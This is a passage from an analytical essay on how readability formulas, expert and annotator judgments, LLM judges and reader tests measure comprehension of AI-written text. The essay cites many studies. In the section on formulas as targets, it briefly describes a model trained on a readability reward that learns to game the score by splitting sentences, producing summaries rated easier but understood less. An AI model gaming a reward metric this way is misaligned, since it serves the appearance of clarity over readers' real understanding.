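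Elling and Lentz tested one such aid, a 15-point checklist called the CCC model, on a patient leaflet for cinnarizine, a medicine for dizziness and travel sickness. Their experts were communication students who had graduated or were about to. Eighteen used the checklist and 14 did not, and the best predictor in each group could win a prize. Elling and Lentz compared the experts' predictions with 28 problems that readers had with the leaflet. Readers had confirmed 17 of these by giving wrong answers on a comprehension test, and at least six readers had mentioned each of the other 11.

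| | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Problems an average expert found (of 28) | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Problems the whole group found (of 28) | 20 | 16 |
| Share of an average expert's predictions that were correct | 18% | 21% |

The checklist made no difference. The group that used it found more problems only because it had more members. An average expert found about 8% of the problems, and the problems found by members of the same group overlapped little more than they would have by chance. If each of the 18 experts had independently found a random 7.5% of the problems, together they would have found about 75%, close to the 71% they actually found.

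Adding experts helps more with listing problems than with estimating how many people will understand a text, because experts tend to make the same error in their estimates. But a larger group also produces more false alarms. Ten experts using the checklist predicted 124 problems in a tax brochure for young people in their first job. Only 39 of these matched any of the 206 problems that readers had reported with one method, and only 16 matched any of the 130 reported with another.

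Some of the false alarms may have been real problems that readers failed to report. In the second of those methods, plus-minus, readers mark what they like and dislike in a text, so they can't mark a misunderstanding they are unaware of. *Reading aloud and the delay of feedback* compared three methods and found that thinking aloud revealed comprehension problems better than plus-minus did. Elling and Lentz asked four specialists in text quality to assess a sample of the unconfirmed problems in the medicine leaflet, and the average marks were below 5 out of 10. But the specialists were also standing in for readers, so their marks can't establish whether the problems were real.

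The curse of knowledge doesn't fully explain these results, because a communication student who knows a lot about writing may know no more about cinnarizine than the patient does. Such experts probably lack information about what readers know and want, as Tullis and Feder suspected of their students.

### Reading effort

A reader can fully understand a text and still find it hard to read. Rudolf Flesch, who devised the formula that Kincaid and colleagues adapted, saw this as a gap in his own method. In 1948 he wrote that data on the "ease and interest with which adults will read" would be far better than children's test results, but that nobody had any.

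Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, measured how easily people read a text, though not how interesting they found it. They recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, as they read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles. The articles come from the same language-teaching site as Vajjala and Lučić's, and each person saw either the original or the teachers' simplified version of each paragraph. The researchers measured how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes moved back. Simplifying the text cut the time per word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers.

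The researchers then tested 20 ways of scoring readability, including six traditional formulas, two commercial systems that schools use, and six LLMs that rated each text by school grade. For each method they calculated

correlation of (score of original − score of simplified version) with (effort on original − effort on simplified version).

Because both versions have the same content, rating economics as harder than football doesn't improve a method's score. The method also has to predict which paragraphs the simplification helped most, so a formula might correctly give every simplified paragraph a lower grade and still do badly.

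All the readability methods predicted this weakly, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Newer methods did no better than older ones, and the two commercial systems were among the worst. The LLMs, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, also did poorly, regardless of how the researchers worded the request. When the researchers stopped controlling for content and compared different texts directly, most methods did better, especially the traditional formulas. Part of the methods' apparent success in that comparison must therefore come from differences in topic rather than in writing.

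The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the preceding words).

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it. A word with a one in eight chance of coming next has a surprisal of 3, and a word with a one in a thousand chance has a surprisal of about 10. "Put" at the end of "The fund has a long put" would probably have a high surprisal, although it is short and common. Gruteke Klein and colleagues took the probabilities from a very small language model. Average word length and word frequency also predicted reading effort about as well as the best readability methods, or better.

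A language model was thus more useful for calculating probabilities than for assessing a text directly. But surprisal predicts reading effort, which differs from understanding. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which simpler versions were much easier for native speakers to read but hardly improved their test scores. The teachers' rewriting evidently saved readers some effort, even though Vajjala and Lučić found no effect on comprehension. Eye movements also vary with interest and familiarity, and the results may not hold for children, older people or texts other than news.

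### Formulas checked against ratings

Most of the recent evaluations compare formulas with people's judgments, which are cheaper to collect than test results. These judgments are often proxies themselves, so a formula that matches them may only repeat the raters' mistakes.

*Traditional Readability Formulas Compared for English* (2023) compared formula grades with the grades experts assigned to 69 stories for the US Common Core school standards. Flesch-Kincaid's grades had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' grades, so the formula put the stories roughly in order. But its grades were so far off in level that giving every story the average grade would have been slightly more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the formula's weights to fit the stories, the correlation rose to 0.67. The weight for sentence length fell from 0.39 to 0.10, and the weight for syllables rose from 11.8 to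 20.9. The formulas fitted the experts' grades for informational texts, poetry and drama so poorly that the researchers did not recalibrate them for those types of text. The new weights also don't help with the fund's long put, which they place at grade −0.4.

The ratings in *Evaluating the Evaluators* are closer to direct judgments, because raters scored how easy they themselves found 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid correlated with the average ratings at only 0.16, the best of eight formulas at 0.37, and the best language model at 0.56. One summary mentioned "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained it as "a very serious lung disease". Raters gave the summary 4.05 out of 5, while most formulas put it at college level or above. These formulas rate a text as harder when it contains a long technical term, even if the writer explains the term.

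Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, compared traditional readability measures and LLM judges on five collections of texts. They call the standard for comparison "human judgments" throughout, but it differed between collections. The table shows the absolute values of the rank correlations for four of the collections.

| Texts | Who decided the level | Flesch grade | Count of difficult words | LLM judge |
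|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | The science writer who prepared them | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Excerpts from books and Wikipedia | Raters comparing pairs of texts | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | Raters choosing an education level | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| School science material | The grade it was written for | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The LLM judge came closest to the human standard every time, and counting difficult words worked better than the Flesch grade. On the fifth collection, a small set of explanations that people had selected, the judge's correlation was 0.73. But no reader took a comprehension test on any of these texts. For the scientific summaries and the school material, a high correlation means that the LLM's ratings matched the writer's intended audience, and the writer may have misjudged that audience.

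Belem and colleagues analysed why raters chose particular levels for 90 of GPT-4's explanations, and the reasons show how such judgments can go wrong. Raters mentioned wording most often, but they also relied on examples and analogies and on when schools teach a topic. One justified a label by saying the concept would come up in undergraduate chemistry. Somebody who has never studied chemistry might still follow a good explanation of it. An LLM that has learned the same associations from its training data would repeat the rater's mistake. The LLMs in Gruteke Klein and colleagues' study had no such advantage over formulas when judged against reading effort.

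Ratings are even harder to predict when raters judge simplified texts side by side with the originals. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, calculated eight readability formulas and 1,066 other text features for two collections of simplified texts. The strongest correlation with people's ratings of simplicity was about 0.2 for sentences and 0.3 for paragraphs, so the best single measure explained less than a tenth of the variation. For paragraphs, the best measure was the change in the number of words.

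### What formulas are still good for

Formulas work best for rough sorting, such as separating stories for young children from stories for teenagers or picking out the densest pages in a large collection of manuals. They cost almost nothing and always score the same text the same way, whereas Duffy and U'Ren note that judges disagree about which texts are easier. A hospital with a thousand leaflets could use a formula to decide which to look at first, since a leaflet that scores at grade 16 probably has very long sentences or many long words. A score of 6 would not show that patients understand a leaflet, so the hospital would still need to test some of the low-scoring ones.

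The evidence gives much less support for using a formula to choose between two versions of the same text. The versions differ less than separate texts do, and they lack the differences in topic that explain part of a formula's success. An LLM judge matches raters' opinions better than a formula does, but that doesn't show how well it predicts comprehension. In Li and colleagues' study, LLMs ranked exam questions by difficulty rather poorly.

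Readability formulas are least suitable as targets. Kincaid and colleagues noted that a writer can lower a text's difficulty score simply by cutting sentences in two. A model can learn to do the same if its training reward includes a formula score, as in Song and colleagues' system. It would earn a higher reward for "The fund has a long put" than for the sentence that explains it. Experimenters have already found AI-written summaries that scored as easier but that readers understood less well.

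## Annotation studies in which raters answer for other people

Many of the people whose ratings served as the standard in readability research were guessing how other readers would respond to a text. AI developers buy large numbers of such guesses through annotation, in which people read a post, comment or chatbot reply and give it a label or score. Several research teams have asked annotators to answer for somebody else and then checked the answers. Some teams compared them with what the writer had intended, some with what the other person said, and some only with the answers of fellow annotators.

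### Matching what the writer intended

Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, had GPT-4 answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, for adults with an elementary-school education, a high-school education or a graduate degree. Raters recruited online then played the part of an educator. They read each explanation without knowing its intended audience and chose the education level it suited best. Three raters judged each explanation, and the majority's choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time across 400 questions, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

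For 40 of the questions, the research team also picked explanations from the web. The elementary ones came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the high-school ones from blogs and general websites, and the graduate ones from journals and research papers. The raters placed 79% of these at the intended level.

Both percentages measure agreement with the intended level, so a mismatch can mean either that the writer missed that level or that the rater misjudged the text. But if raters misjudged GPT-4's explanations no more often than the web ones, their mistakes account for at most 21 of the 50 points of mismatch, and the rest come from GPT-4 missing the level. GPT-4's versions were also very similar, with sentences averaging 18 words in the elementary explanations and 20 in the graduate ones. One elementary explanation said that blood types depend on "antigens, on the surface of red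 blood cells", and the raters were probably right to put it at high-school level.

The 79% doesn't measure how well the raters judged readers either. Someone can recognise the style of a research paper without knowing who would understand it. The three versions of the *Guardian* articles also differed recognisably in style, yet the version made little difference to how much Vajjala and Lučić's readers understood.

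Joshi and colleagues then recruited adults from each educational group, including graduates in physics and in psychology, to judge for themselves. Each learner read an explanation and said whether it introduced a new concept and, if so, whether the concept connected with something they already knew. Learners who found nothing new received a harder version, and those who couldn't connect the new concept received an easier one. An explanation counted as informative if the learner answered yes to both questions. GPT-4's explanations were informative about 20% less often than the web explanations, in relative terms (for example, 40% of the time instead of 50%).

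The learner study used only GPT-4 explanations that the educators had placed at the intended level. For physics graduates, these were both informative and at the graduate level on only 19% of questions. An explanation had to contain something new to count as informative, though, and a physicist who already knows why the sky is blue will learn nothing even from an answer at the right level. The low figure therefore may not mean that the educators were wrong about graduates.

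To check the educators' judgments directly, researchers could test readers on the same texts, including those the educators placed at a different level from the one GPT-4 was asked to write for. For example, the educators could predict what share of each educational group would understand the explanation of blood types. Researchers would then give it to perhaps 50 adults from each group and ask a question that it answers, such as how the red blood cells of people with type A and type B blood differ. Repeating this for a hundred explanations would show whether the educators' predictions were too high or too low, and whether they ranked the explanations correctly by difficulty.

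The readers would also have to resemble the audience. Joshi and colleagues' least-schooled learners had each already completed at least 1,000 tasks on the recruitment site, so they were probably more practised readers than most adults with as little schooling.

### How much it helps to resemble the other person

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treated people's labels for their own posts as the correct answers. They asked 123 US social media users to upload posts from the past year and mark the emotions each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", which produced 729 labelled posts. Three people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race then marked the emotions they thought the writer had expressed. So did three people who differed from the writer in at least two of those respects, and five LLMs, all now long superseded.

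One author introduced a pet dove and chose love, excitement and optimism. Suppose a rater picks love and joy for that post. Precision is the share of the rater's choices that the author also made, here one in two. Recall is the share of the author's choices that the rater found, here one in three. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This rater scores 0.4, and a perfect rater would score 1. The researchers took a majority vote within each group of raters, calculated the three measures for each emotion, and then averaged them across emotions.

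| Raters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who resembled the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who did not | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Raters who resembled the author had an F1 score 0.04 higher than raters who didn't when the researchers combined votes, and 0.02 higher (0.30 against 0.28) when they scored raters individually. Both differences were statistically significant, but both groups missed most of what the authors reported. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race did not change their median scores.

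The LLMs scored higher because they found more of the authors' emotions, but the emotions they named were correct no more often than those named by people who resembled the author. The voting rule may have exaggerated the LLMs' lead. An emotion counted for a group of three people only if two of them named it, and with so many options, people who noticed different emotions could easily end up with no joint answer. On at least half of the posts, the dissimilar raters' vote contained none of the author's emotions. The LLMs generally agreed with one another more than people did, so more of their labels would have passed a vote.

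Even a perfect reader of emotions would not have scored 1, because the authors' labels were flawed. Some authors marked a post as neutral although it contained emotional language, and some labels looked careless. Li, Zhou and colleagues kept the doubtful labels because no outsider can verify what an author felt.

Political similarity is harder to assess. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed ratings of 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend people of another political leaning. The correct answers were the target group's own ratings. In the table, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

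| Who predicted for whom | Agreement of predictors with the target group | Agreement within the target group | Agreement among the predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.127 | 0.139 | 0.172 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.188 |
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.164 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.183 | 0.176 | 0.220 |
| Democrats for Independents | 0.145 | 0.208 | 0.143 |
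| Republicans for Independents | 0.171 | 0.208 | 0.141 |

Independents came closer to each party's own ratings than the opposing party did, but none of these figures differs significantly from what randomly formed groups of raters would produce. If the pattern is real, it may be because people in the political middle understand both sides better.

The low figures in the first column don't by themselves show that raters predicted badly, because nobody can agree closely with a group that is itself divided. Republicans' ratings agreed with one another's at only 0.139, slightly less than the predictions Independents made for them agreed with their ratings. A yes-or-no prediction can't express such a division. In the toxicity experiment, proxies estimated what percentage of a group would object, so they could answer 50% for a group they thought was evenly split.

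Asking people to think like somebody else may not have helped at all. Democrats' own opinions agreed with those of everyone outside their party at 0.148, while their predictions for Republicans and Independents scored 0.127 and 0.145. Republicans' own opinions scored 0.154, and their predictions for the other two groups scored 0.140 and 0.171. The comparison is rough because "everyone outside the party" combines two groups, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

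This evidence suggests that matching raters to an audience by age, gender, race or politics would bring a small improvement at best. In the toxicity experiment, people who judged for their own gender also showed less bias, though the advantage was uneven.

### What agreement among proxies shows

When Democrats predicted what would offend Republicans, they agreed with one another (0.172) more than with actual Republicans (0.127). Republicans agreed with one another more when they predicted for Democrats (0.164) than when they rated for themselves (0.139). Each party seems to have shared a picture of the other. Raters who share a picture will give similar answers even if it is inaccurate, and averaging their answers does not remove the error they share.

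Low agreement can still be a sign of careless rating. When Pandita and colleagues removed the 25 raters who agreed least with everybody else, the Democrats' agreement with Republicans rose from 0.127 to 0.166. But part of that rise was automatic, because the filter also removed dissenters from the group whose opinions were treated as correct.

Raters can also agree closely because they share a point of view. *PersonaCUABench*, a test by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), measures how well AI agents carry out tasks in a web browser, such as booking a stay or sending an email. The users are 44 invented people, each described by traits such as age, income and patience. An LLM plays the user, makes the request in that person's style and rates the result from 1 to 5. For 990 results, two human annotators also read the conversation, along with the user's description if there was one, and rated how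 satisfied the user would be.

The two annotators each gave exactly the same rating as the LLM playing the user on about 37% of the results. One was within one point of that LLM on about 78% of the results, and the other on about 80%. Both agreed more often with a second LLM that read the conversation as an outside judge, giving the same rating 49% and 58% of the time. This higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the outside judge was the better rater.

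A check on completed and failed tasks suggests otherwise. On tasks that change something on a website, the outside judge rated a completed task above a failed one about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. The LLM playing the user did so 62% of the time, and 76% once it had information about what had changed on the site. The annotators and the outside judge may have agreed with one another because they were all observers.

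But completing a task is different from satisfying a user. In 138 failed attempts at website tasks, the agent had stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review it first. The study had no real users, so it couldn't measure actual satisfaction. Li, Cao and colleagues write that simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real people.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement in a similar exercise. Six graduate students read pairs of answers to programming problems and chose the one that would better suit a described user, who was either a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original problems, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with LLM judges 89% of the time.

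These comparisons were easier than most because the researchers had filtered them by length and kept only those on which at least two LLM judges agreed. Across all the comparisons, the LLM judges agreed with one another 78% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the problems to suit each user, the answers grew longer and agreement fell, but the results were inconclusive because there were only eight such comparisons.

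The descriptions also spelled out what each user wanted from an answer, so raters could agree by following the same instructions. On the original problems, the LLM judges nearly always preferred GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner and GPT-5.1 for the advanced developer. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, tended to write long answers like a tutor's, while GPT-5.1 was more concise. After the researchers rewrote the problems to suit the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the comparisons judged for the beginner. The researchers didn't ask any actual beginners, and agreement among graduate students and LLMs doesn't show how many beginners might want a tutor and how many might want only ten lines of working code.

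*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges against real people's opinions, using the average ratings of a group of participants as the truth. GPT-5 tracked that average more closely than 29 of the 36 participants did, and about as closely as the average of two participants' ratings did. Adding more people to a panel brought its average much closer to the whole group's, while adding more LLM judges helped only a little.

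The participants were reporting their own reactions and had no reason to aim for the average, which makes GPT-5's lead over most of them less impressive. The researchers also measured correlation, which depends on the order of the ratings, not their level.

### Which qualities outsiders judge best

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, gave online workers 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers took the perspective of the person looking for a film and scored 18 qualities from 1 to 5. After the researchers removed careless workers, each conversation had an average of about five ratings.

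The people who had wanted a film did not rate these conversations, so the study had no truth to compare with. It measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects differences between conversations instead of differences between raters:

reliability = D / (D + E / k).

D is the variance between conversations, E is the variance from raters' personal standards and other noise, and k is the number of raters. If the conversations hardly differ on some quality, D is small, and even careful raters will have low reliability.

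| Quality | One rater | About five raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

The last column is calculated from the formula, using 0.75, the level that Müller and colleagues call good. Raters were much more consistent about whether the recommendations worked than about whether the two speakers got on. The figure for humanness may also be low because both speakers in every conversation were human, so the conversations differed very little in how human they seemed. Raters might well have agreed more on transcripts from a mixture of good and bad chatbots.

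Reliable ratings of accuracy could still be wrong. The raters' scores for accuracy, ease of use, usefulness and transparency rose and fell together, and so did their scores for satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every score. A rater who reads a friendly exchange ending in "Great, I'll watch it tonight!" will probably score the recommendation as accurate, although only the user can tell whether it was, after watching the film.

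Outsiders also seem to judge emotions best when the wording makes them explicit. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, the posts on which raters matched the author almost perfectly had explicit cues, such as "happy" for joy, "thank you" for gratitude or a direct question for confusion. The posts they misread included some without such cues and many from Reddit discussions, where the raters couldn't see the rest of the conversation. Relief and realisation were hard for everybody. People who resembled the author did as well as or better than the LLMs on grief, sadness and curiosity.

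The browser tasks fit this pattern. The two annotators agreed with an LLM judge 86% and 88% of the time on whether the agent had met a particular requirement, such as reporting a price from a page it had visited. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 and 0.75. For satisfaction, with the LLM playing the user, kappa was only 0.37 and 0.44, even though that version gives partial credit for near misses. A developer can therefore put more trust in an outsider's answer to "Does the reply say how many hours to wait after a meal?" than to "Would the patient be satisfied?"

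### From emotion and offence to comprehension

The emotion scores of 0.28 to 0.40 can't serve as estimates of how accurately raters predict understanding. Raters judging emotion work out what an author felt from what the author wrote, but raters judging comprehension have nothing written by the reader and must imagine where that reader will go wrong. The emotion scores also depend on the list of 27 emotions, the voting rule and the authors' own labelling, none of which has a counterpart in a question about a medicine.

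How raters need to resemble the audience may depend on what they are judging. A doctor and a patient of the same age, gender and race may react alike to a sexist remark but understand a leaflet very differently. For comprehension, a developer would do better to match raters to the audience on subject knowledge and reading ability. None of these experiments varied either one, so the small gains from demographic matching don't show how much this would help.

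Matching raters to the audience by knowledge also has a drawback. A rater who knows as little about antibiotics as the patient will notice an unfamiliar word like "antigen", but may take "on an empty stomach" to mean "when I feel hungry" and give the reply full marks. People know when they find a comment offensive, but they often don't know when they have misunderstood an instruction, and are then likely to predict that other people will understand it too.

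The LLMs' advantage over human raters may not transfer either. LLMs learn from what people write online, and people write a great deal about what angers and delights them but seldom about which sentence of a leaflet they misread. This may partly explain why LLMs that were fairly good at estimating how many people would find a comment toxic were so poor at predicting which exam questions students would find hard.

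The problems with agreement do transfer, because they don't depend on the subject. A halo effect is also likely when raters score clarity alongside accuracy, tone and helpfulness, since they may give a warm, well-organised reply a high mark for clarity even if it leaves out the two hours.

Comprehension has an advantage over emotion and offence in such studies because researchers can check a reader's understanding against the text. A patient who plans to take the next capsule straight after lunch has misunderstood the instruction, however clear they say it was. By contrast, no one can disprove an author's claim that a post was neutral, and when Republicans disagree about what is offensive, the group has no single right answer.

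## Experiments that test people who read AI-written text

A developer who distrusts a doctor's guess about patients can have the patients rate replies themselves, so nobody has to imagine being someone else. But patients who rate how well they understood a reply are still estimating, and educational psychologists have spent decades checking such estimates.

### How well readers know what they have understood

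In the usual experiment, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test about each one, and then take the tests. The researchers calculate the correlation between each person's predictions and scores. This correlation shows how well people predict which texts they will score higher on, but it doesn't detect whether their predictions are too high or too low overall.

Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. If predictions and scores follow bell curves, the chance that a person can say which of two texts he or she understood better is

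1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

where r is the correlation. For an r of 0.24, the chance is about 58%, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

Readers are probably somewhat better judges than this correlation suggests, because a short test measures understanding imprecisely and lucky guesses lower the correlation even for a reader who judges well. But readers judge less accurately when the texts cover overlapping topics, and two replies to the same question overlap almost completely.

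Readers can't directly observe their own comprehension, so they infer it from other signs, such as how familiar the subject is, how smoothly the text reads and how many details they remember. All of these signs can suggest that a reader understands the text when they don't. The antibiotic patient could repeat "on an empty stomach" word for word but still planned to take the capsule straight after lunch.

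People judge their understanding of texts more accurately if they first summarise each one from memory, provided they wait a while after reading it. By then their memory of the exact wording has faded, so summarising tests whether they grasped the main ideas. Like teach-back, this method has readers restate the content before anyone asks whether they understood it.

A developer can also average many readers' ratings, but if a smooth style makes everybody feel well informed, averaging won't remove that error. The correlation of 0.24 describes individuals, so it doesn't show how often average ratings identify the clearer text. To find that out, researchers have to give different versions of a text to many readers and collect both ratings and test scores.

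### Similar ratings, different test scores

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, did this with 50 abstracts from biomedical journals. Each abstract already had a plain-language summary written by a person, and GPT-4 wrote six more from the abstract, each with a different prompt. Four prompts were each for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), a fifth was for all four, and the sixth had no particular aim.

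The readers were 150 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. None had medical training or graduate-level coursework in biology, but three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. With the summary in front of them, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and findings. They also rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down everything they could remember. Finally, they compared the summary with the scientific abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it gave enough background.

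Readers rated the GPT-4 summaries about as highly as the human ones. The only significant difference was that GPT-4's summaries written to be informative got lower ratings for background. GPT-4's summaries written to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. But readers of the human summaries answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, a difference that a developer who collected only ratings would have missed.

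A developer who had used readability formulas to choose among the summaries would have chosen the wrong ones. Flesch-Kincaid and two similar formulas scored all six sets of GPT-4 summaries as significantly easier than the human summaries. They showed no significant difference between the human summaries and the scientific abstracts.

The recall task is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues report slightly better recall for some of the GPT-4 summaries in their results, though the difference was not significant, but in their discussion they describe recall as better for the human summaries. They scored recall by counting the words a reader's notes shared with the summary. The recall scores are therefore weak evidence for either kind of summary, because a reader would score well by repeating phrases without understanding them and badly by explaining the point in other words.

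Ratings did predict comprehension, but only weakly. Guo and colleagues analyzed 459 responses from people who passed an attention check and took a typical amount of time. For each standard deviation increase in a rating, test scores were higher by from 3.7 percentage points (for simplicity) to 4.8 points (for faithfulness). On a three-question test, 4 points is about one more correct answer for every eight readers. These differences correspond to correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.14.

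Even that may overstate how accurate ratings are, because readers answered the questions before rating the summaries. Someone who had just struggled with a question about the results had reason to give the summary a lower simplicity rating, a hint that raters don't get if they never take a test. Readers who called themselves experts on a summary's topic scored lowest on the questions, and they tended to spend less time on the task.

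An automated measure called QAEval predicted test scores about as well as the simplicity ratings did. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the new summary. Most of the usual automated scores had no significant link with comprehension in the same responses. Those scores count the words a summary shares with a reference text or estimate how fluent it is.

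### Did the questions favour the human summaries?

Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the comprehension questions, because GPT-4 might have been biased towards its own summaries. The researchers reviewed the questions and used the same ones for all seven versions. They do not say which text Llama 3 based the questions on, though this affects how the result should be interpreted.

If Llama 3 based its questions on the human summary, that summary was certain to contain every answer, while GPT-4's might have left some out. For example, a human summary might say that researchers followed 200 nurses for a year, and GPT-4's only that they followed a group of nurses. A question about the study's length would then count against GPT-4's summary, however clear it was. If Llama 3 used the scientific abstract instead, neither summary had this advantage. Human writers could also draw on the whole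 paper, while GPT-4 saw only the abstract.

The human summaries were also the shortest on average, and readers could look at the text while they answered, so a shorter text gave them less to search. The difference in scores may therefore reflect length as well as clarity and content.

A missing fact matters to a reader who needs it, so the result still counts against the GPT-4 summaries. But a developer would fix an omission differently from a confusing sentence. To separate the two problems, researchers could mark which answers each summary contains and compare scores only on questions whose answers appear in both versions.

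### Experiments in which the AI's version did better

Google ran a much larger trial of text simplification. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, gave 4,563 people short texts on medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, or aerospace and computer science. They excluded anyone with an educational background in the subject and randomly assigned the rest to read the originals, versions simplified by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions, each with five possible answers.

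Readers answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified ones. Assuming readers guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, they knew about 30% of the answers with the originals and 35% with the simplified texts. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when readers could not look back at the text, although scores for both versions were up to 9 points lower.

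Readers also found the simplified texts easier and felt more confident in their answers, but their gains in confidence did not match their gains in accuracy across subjects. Confidence rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, but Guidroz and colleagues mention no improvement in accuracy for either. In aerospace and computer science, accuracy rose by 3.8 points without a significant rise in confidence.

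Readers also did better with AI-written text in an older experiment. In July 2023, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, asked 120 Americans to read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions each. For each case, participants were randomly assigned either a summary by legal professionals from the website Justia or one that GPT-4 had written at a seventh-grade reading level. Almost everyone could name the area of law. When asked which way the court had ruled, for example for or against a labour union, about 80% were right with the GPT-4 summary and roughly 70% with the Justia one.

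That question had only two possible answers, so people who hadn't understood the text would still have been right about half the time by guessing. GPT-4's instructions may have helped too. The researchers told it to persuade the reader that the court's conclusion was right, and it is easy to tell which way a court ruled from a text that argues for the ruling. The result is good evidence that readers understood the outcome, but it is little evidence of whether they followed the legal reasoning.

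Readers found the GPT-4 summaries clearer than the Justia ones, and more of them would have shared one with a friend. Readers without a college degree preferred the GPT-4 summaries by a wider margin. A readability formula also placed the GPT-4 summaries at the level of plain English and the Justia ones at university level. Such formulas are most reliable when texts differ this much.

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and adapted each AI-written summary to its reader. The 50 participants, who had no medical background, each first read three plain-language summaries of medical evidence from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. The reviews' authors or editors had written these summaries. For three other reviews, participants asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, then read an AI-written summary tailored to those questions.

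Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 for the expert summaries and 9.83 for the personalised ones. Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice might have raised their later scores. However, scores jumped when the format changed instead of rising steadily throughout, which fits an effect of the new format better than gradual practice.

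The advantage may have come more from the conversation than from the summary. Participants who read a personalised summary had first discussed the research with a chatbot, while those who read an expert summary had only marked which terms they knew and what more they wanted explained. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions also differed in length and style. If another group had the same conversation and then read the Cochrane summary, researchers could see how much the personalised text added.

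Neither the readers' ratings nor the questions would necessarily reveal a false explanation in a personalised text. The questions covered why researchers had done a study and what they found, not the background that an AI might add. In a separate test of GPT-5.2, adding a structured profile of the reader reduced the share of explanatory claims that an automated check could confirm, from 64% to 51%. An unconfirmed claim may still be true, but a lay reader is unlikely to be able to tell whether it is.

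### Why the results differ

| AI-written text | Comparison text | Test scores with the AI text | Ratings of the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 summaries of biomedical research | Plain-language summaries by people | Lower | About the same |
| Gemini simplifications on six subjects | Original texts | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4 summaries of court decisions | Summaries by legal professionals | Higher | Higher |
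| Personalised summaries after a chat | Plain-language summaries by experts | Higher | Higher |

The model's ability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 did worse than human writers on biomedical research and better on court decisions. A more likely reason is that a text few people understand is easier to improve on than one a careful writer has already explained. The biomedical summaries were written for lay readers, whereas the Justia summaries were, by the formula, as hard to read as texts for university graduates. The Gemini trial used originals that nobody had simplified, and readers gained most on biomedical articles, where many of the questions had been hard to answer from the original.

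The researchers also took different precautions against losing information. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a summary and used it as written. Google's system went through 824 rounds of changes to its instructions. In each round, other models scored sample texts for readability and for claims that the simplified version had dropped, distorted or added. Google's system was therefore less likely than GPT-4 to leave out the answer to a question.

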